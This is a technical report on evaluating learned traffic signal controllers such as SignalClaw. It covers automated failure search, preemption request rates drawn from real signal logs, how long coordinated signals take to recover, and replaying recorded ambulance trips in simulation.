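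Automated search tries to find the bad combinations with far fewer runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes the basic procedure, in which a search program chooses starting conditions and runs the controller, repeating until the controller fails. The simplest version chooses conditions at random. If one combination in 1,000 causes a failure, random search needs 1,000 runs on average, or about 57 hours on the same machine. A better version uses earlier results to choose conditions, including failures of weaker versions of the controller during training. For SignalClaw, the simulations in which discarded rules failed could guide the search.

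The published examples come from automated driving and other control problems, so the savings may not carry over to traffic signals. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) describes methods for finding failures in learned braking systems. One guided method needed an average of 6 simulated episodes to find a failure in one case and 36 in another. A method that generates new cases from past failures did worse when those failures were unlike the ones it had to find.

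Readable controllers need this kind of test too. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trains other agents in the simulation to make a rule-based driving system fail. Engineers can read each of SignalClaw's short rules, but the outcome also depends on when the system switches between them and on queues at 16 intersections, neither of which the code alone reveals.

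A search can also produce situations that would never happen. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main difficulty is finding scenarios that expose failures but remain plausible. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures, addresses this by estimating the probability of everything the surrounding agents do. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) added a model of which situations people judge critical and found failures with more safety violations.

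When testing traffic signal controllers, it is better to search for cases where the learned controller does much worse than simple preemption with exactly the same traffic. A search for the longest ambulance delay would soon close every lane on the ambulance's route, and no controller could do anything about that. If the ambulance waits 90 seconds under the learned controller and 10 under simple preemption, the difference points to a fault in the learned controller. If it waits 300 seconds under both, the scenario is probably one that no controller could handle.

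Testers should also run a separate search for bad cases on each controller, with the same number of runs, and then test every controller on all the cases found. If they search for bad cases only for SignalClaw and then run the others on them, SignalClaw will look worse than it is. They should list these results separately from the factorial ones.

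## What records from real signals say about event frequency and field performance

Testers choose how many ambulances to send through a simulation, but many real traffic signals log how many request a green light. In one common system, an emitter on the vehicle sends an optical signal to a detector at the intersection. The equipment records the time, direction and duration of each request, and whether the vehicle got a green light.

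### How often signals receive a preemption request

*Analysis of the Characteristics of Emergency Vehicle Operations in the Washington D.C. Region* covers logs from two counties. In Fairfax County, Virginia, six signals on Route 1 each averaged between 5.7 and 11.6 requests a day over 53 days in the summer of 2002. The busiest, at Southgate Drive, is the first signal northbound crews reach from the local fire station. In Montgomery County, Maryland, 25 signals averaged 12.6 requests a day over five weekdays in April 2000, with a range from 0.4 to 35.8. *The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed* (Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues, 2010) cites a report of as many as 400 preemptions a week, or about 57 a day, at some signals in Las Vegas.

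SignalClaw's ambulances enter a grid of 16 intersections every 300 or 120 seconds, and each one passes only some of the signals. If it passes four, an average signal gets 12 × 4 / 16 = 3 ambulances an hour in the lighter scenario and 7.5 in the heavier one, which is 72 or 180 a day. Dividing these figures by the real rate gives the oversampling factor:

| Signal | Requests a day | Factor, every 300 s | Factor, every 120 s |
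|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, Popkins Lane (quietest of six) | 5.7 | 13 | 32 |
| Route 1, Southgate Drive (busiest of six) | 11.6 | 6 | 16 |
| Montgomery County, average of 25 | 12.6 | 6 | 14 |
| Montgomery County, busiest | 35.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Las Vegas, highest reported | 57 | 1.3 | 3 |

Wei and colleagues send ten ambulances an hour through a single intersection, about 21 times the rate at Southgate Drive.

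The factor also depends on the time of day. In the morning peak, the Route 1 signals received one request every three to six hours, so events in SignalClaw's lighter scenario are 9 to 18 times as frequent.

Real requests are also less evenly spaced than SignalClaw's. If they arrived independently and at the same average rate every day, the standard deviation of the daily count would be √11.6 = 3.4 at Southgate Drive and 2.4 at Popkins Lane. The actual values were 4.4 and 3.7, so some days were unusually busy. About 27% of requests on Route 1 involved two or more emergency vehicles travelling together. A test with single ambulances at fixed intervals includes neither the unusually busy days nor the groups of vehicles.

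### Buses and blocked lanes

From 2003, buses on Route 1 could also request priority. In one week that April, the six signals each received an average of 4 to 18 bus requests a day, with a maximum of 43. One of SignalClaw's bus lines runs a bus every 180 seconds, so 20 buses an hour pass each signal on its route. That is more than the busiest Route 1 signal received in an average day, although it would be normal on a major city bus route.

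The same week's log gives a rough idea of how often special vehicles got in each other's way. Of 893 requests, the signals denied 15, of which 12 came from emergency vehicles and 3 from buses. The usual reason for denying an emergency vehicle was a simultaneous request from another one. A tester with time for only a few mixed scenarios might therefore start with two emergency vehicles at one signal. (The count leaves out any bus that got a green and then lost it to an emergency vehicle.)

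Preemption logs don't record broken-down trucks, so rates for blocked lanes have to come from other records, such as police reports or a traffic control centre's incident list. T-REX bases the length of its blockages on recorded incidents, but it puts two in every one-hour incident run. As a hypothetical example, if a real network of the same size had one blockage every two days, two in an hour would be 96 times the normal frequency. If it had four a day, two in an hour would be 12 times the normal frequency. Testers also need to check how the records define duration, because an incident may stay on the list after the lane has reopened.

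### How long signals and traffic take to recover

Most preemptions are short. They averaged 16 to 26 seconds at the Route 1 signals, 25 seconds in the Las Vegas study and 47.5 seconds in Montgomery County. A longer delay can follow if the signal belongs to a coordinated group, in which signals share a cycle length and time their greens so that drivers can pass several in a row. Preemption puts the signal out of sync with the others, and the signal then changes the length of its next few cycles to realign with them.

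Suppose a signal with a 160-second cycle is 40 seconds behind and can change each cycle by up to 16 seconds. If it shortens its cycles, it returns to coordination in three cycles, or just over seven minutes. If it can only lengthen them, it has to fall back another 120 seconds, which takes eight cycles, or about 23 minutes. In a study for Virginia's transport department, Park, Yun and Best describe choosing the best recovery strategy as one of the challenges of preemption at coordinated signals.

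In Las Vegas, signals took an average of 198 seconds to return to coordination, almost eight times as long as the preemption, with a range of 9 to 543 seconds. Teng and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary traffic over seven days in 2006, using GPS data from vans that carry disabled and older passengers. They counted a van as affected if it reached or left the intersection within a set period of one to six minutes after a preemption began. Affected vans were 7% slower than normal when travelling in the same direction as the emergency vehicle and 8% slower on cross streets. Oncoming vans showed no clear change.

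Speeds also varied more during preemption, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a possible safety hazard. Some of the increase could come from how they calculated speeds. If the normal speed on each stretch of road is an average over many trips and the preemption speed comes from one or two, the preemption speeds will vary more even if preemption has no effect.

None of these figures shows when traffic returned to normal. A signal can return to coordination while a queue remains, and the van speeds are averages over the whole period. Guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), *Appendix N*, says the disruption from an emergency vehicle can be momentary or very long-lasting. *Development of Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies on Smart Corridors* (Roy, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulation of several New York City sites where recovery took at most four signal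 cycles, which would be nearly 11 minutes with 160-second cycles.

Some tests of learned controllers end too soon to include this recovery. If SignalClaw's 30 ambulances enter every 120 seconds from the start of the run, the last one has two minutes before the run ends. EMVLight's runs on the artificial grid leave ten minutes for the emergency trip and the recovery combined. Continuing each run for 15 minutes after the last ambulance leaves would cover four 160-second cycles and the longest transition in Las Vegas.

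Frequent calls also leave less time between events. At 7.5 calls an hour, a coordinated signal with the average times from Las Vegas would spend about 46% of its time (223 of every 480 seconds) in preemption or transition, compared with about 3% at Southgate Drive's rate. Reweighting the runs cannot correct for that difference. A learned controller that chooses each phase freely has no timing plan to return to, so it could outperform coordinated signals after a preemption even if it handles the ambulance no better.

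### Learned controllers on real streets

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no reinforcement learning controller in use on real streets, and suggested that researchers had focused on new methods and neglected the other work needed for deployment. They listed four obstacles: detector errors, unreliable communication between intersections, rules that require safe and explainable decisions, and the variety of road users.

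More recent work still treats deployment as a future step. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) identifies unexpected demand outside the training set as a key challenge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that researchers often compare learned controllers mainly with fixed-time control, although adaptive control is the prevailing practice in the field. A controller could therefore do well in published tests and still be no better than the system a city already has. *Sim2Signal*, a set of benchmarks for moving signal controllers from simulation to reality, appeared only in September 2026.

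A signal control study described as "real-world" may use real traffic data without deploying the controller. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. In that simulation, the controller cut average delay along the corridor by 4.9% to 19.9% compared with actuated control. *A Model based Deep Q Learning Algorithm for Traffic Signal Timing Control* (2020) describes a controller trained on number-plate records and compared with field data from the adaptive system SCOOT. If the learned controller's delays are estimated with a model and the baseline's are measured in the field, an error in the model can look like an improvement.

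None of these works reports how a learned controller on a real street handled an ambulance, a surge or a blocked lane. This is weak evidence that no such record exists, since a city or company may have one it hasn't published. A useful report would give the sites, the dates, the number of events of each kind, and how often engineers switched the controller off.

### What a log leaves out

Even a detailed log from a learned controller would contain few of the hardest cases. A Route 1 signal that receives one request every three to six hours would log only 26 to 53 requests during the morning peak over 53 days. If a nearby lane were blocked 2% of the time, a figure invented for illustration, at most about one of those requests would coincide with a blockage.

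Each event also happens only once, under one controller, so field records can't show how another controller would have handled it. The City of San José used automated records of fire vehicle trips since 2018 to study its preemption system. Fire vehicles took about 10 seconds longer per intersection at county signals, which lacked the system, but the city attributes only some of that difference to preemption. The county intersections might also be larger or busier, for example.

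Timing can also have a large effect. In Roy and colleagues' simulation, mean travel time for eastbound traffic on a cross street ranged from 136 to 193 seconds, depending on when the emergency vehicle entered during one 160-second cycle. An analyst cannot tell from a single recorded event how much of the delay came from the controller and how much from the timing.

Logs also miss some events. The Route 1 equipment recorded a few requests that were too weak to trigger preemption, but an ambulance with a broken emitter would leave no entry. Comparing the log with dispatch records or vehicle GPS data would help find these trips.

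Analysts sometimes remove unusual events when they clean the data. In the Montgomery County study, they replaced two very long average preemption times, 128 and 150 seconds, with the average from other days. These may have been logging errors, but a tester of rare events would want to examine long preemptions.

### Replaying recorded events

A tester can compare several controllers on the same real emergency by replaying it in a calibrated simulation. The tester takes the start time and route of a logged ambulance trip, adds the traffic counts from that hour, and runs the simulation with the signal plan that was in use. If the queues, travel times and preemption lengths are close to the recorded ones, the tester repeats the run with the learned controller and again with simple preemption. Only the ambulance's start time and route should stay fixed, because its recorded arrival time at each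 signal depended on the old controller, and copying those times would hide any time the new controller saved.

Roy and colleagues use a similar method, but they simulate a representative trip instead of replaying logged ones. They modelled 6.2 miles of Peachtree Industrial Boulevard, the road near Atlanta that Guin and colleagues also used. They took the signal plans from the field controllers and used GPS records of emergency vehicles to help choose the route. They then adjusted driving speeds and the gaps between cars to match field data. After these adjustments, a northbound trip along the whole road took 857 seconds in the model, compared with 825 on Google Maps and 960 on another traffic data service.

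Over 32 entry times and ten random seeds, conventional preemption saved the emergency vehicle an average of about 73 seconds across eight intersections, and a method that starts preemption earlier when the queue is longer saved 142 seconds. The earlier start added almost no further delay on one side street, where mean travel time in the two cycles after preemption was 131 seconds, compared with 130 with the conventional method and 107 without preemption.

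The method that starts preemption earlier would be a hard baseline for a learned controller to beat. With *n* cars waiting, it starts preemption 9 + 4*n* seconds before the emergency vehicle is due. For ten cars, that is 49 seconds, when a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is still about 680 metres away, far beyond the 200 metres at which SignalClaw detects an ambulance. The method also needs the queue length, which *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* describes as a significant data requirement.

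A model that matches ordinary traffic can still simulate emergency trips inaccurately. Roy and colleagues' simulated emergency vehicle cannot pass a red light or use the oncoming lanes. Teng and colleagues note that real crews in heavy traffic sometimes cross the median to get past a queue. The simulation may therefore overstate how long an emergency vehicle waits without preemption, and so how much preemption helps. Comparing simulated emergency trips with GPS records of real ones would test the model better than checking ordinary travel times alone.

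Replay is feasible but takes a lot of computing time. Roy and colleagues' model ran at four times real speed with the queue-based method and software versions of some field controllers. A 90-minute run would then take about 23 minutes, and replaying all 615 requests logged at Southgate Drive would take about 230 hours per controller. A tester could instead replay a sample that overrepresents long preemptions and closely spaced calls, then weight the results to match how often those events really occur.

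In the 2020 study with number-plate data, using a neural network to predict traffic cut testing time from about 40 hours in SUMO to 1.2 hours. But a network trained mostly on normal days may predict traffic around a blocked lane badly, so the tester would still need to check rare events in a full simulation.
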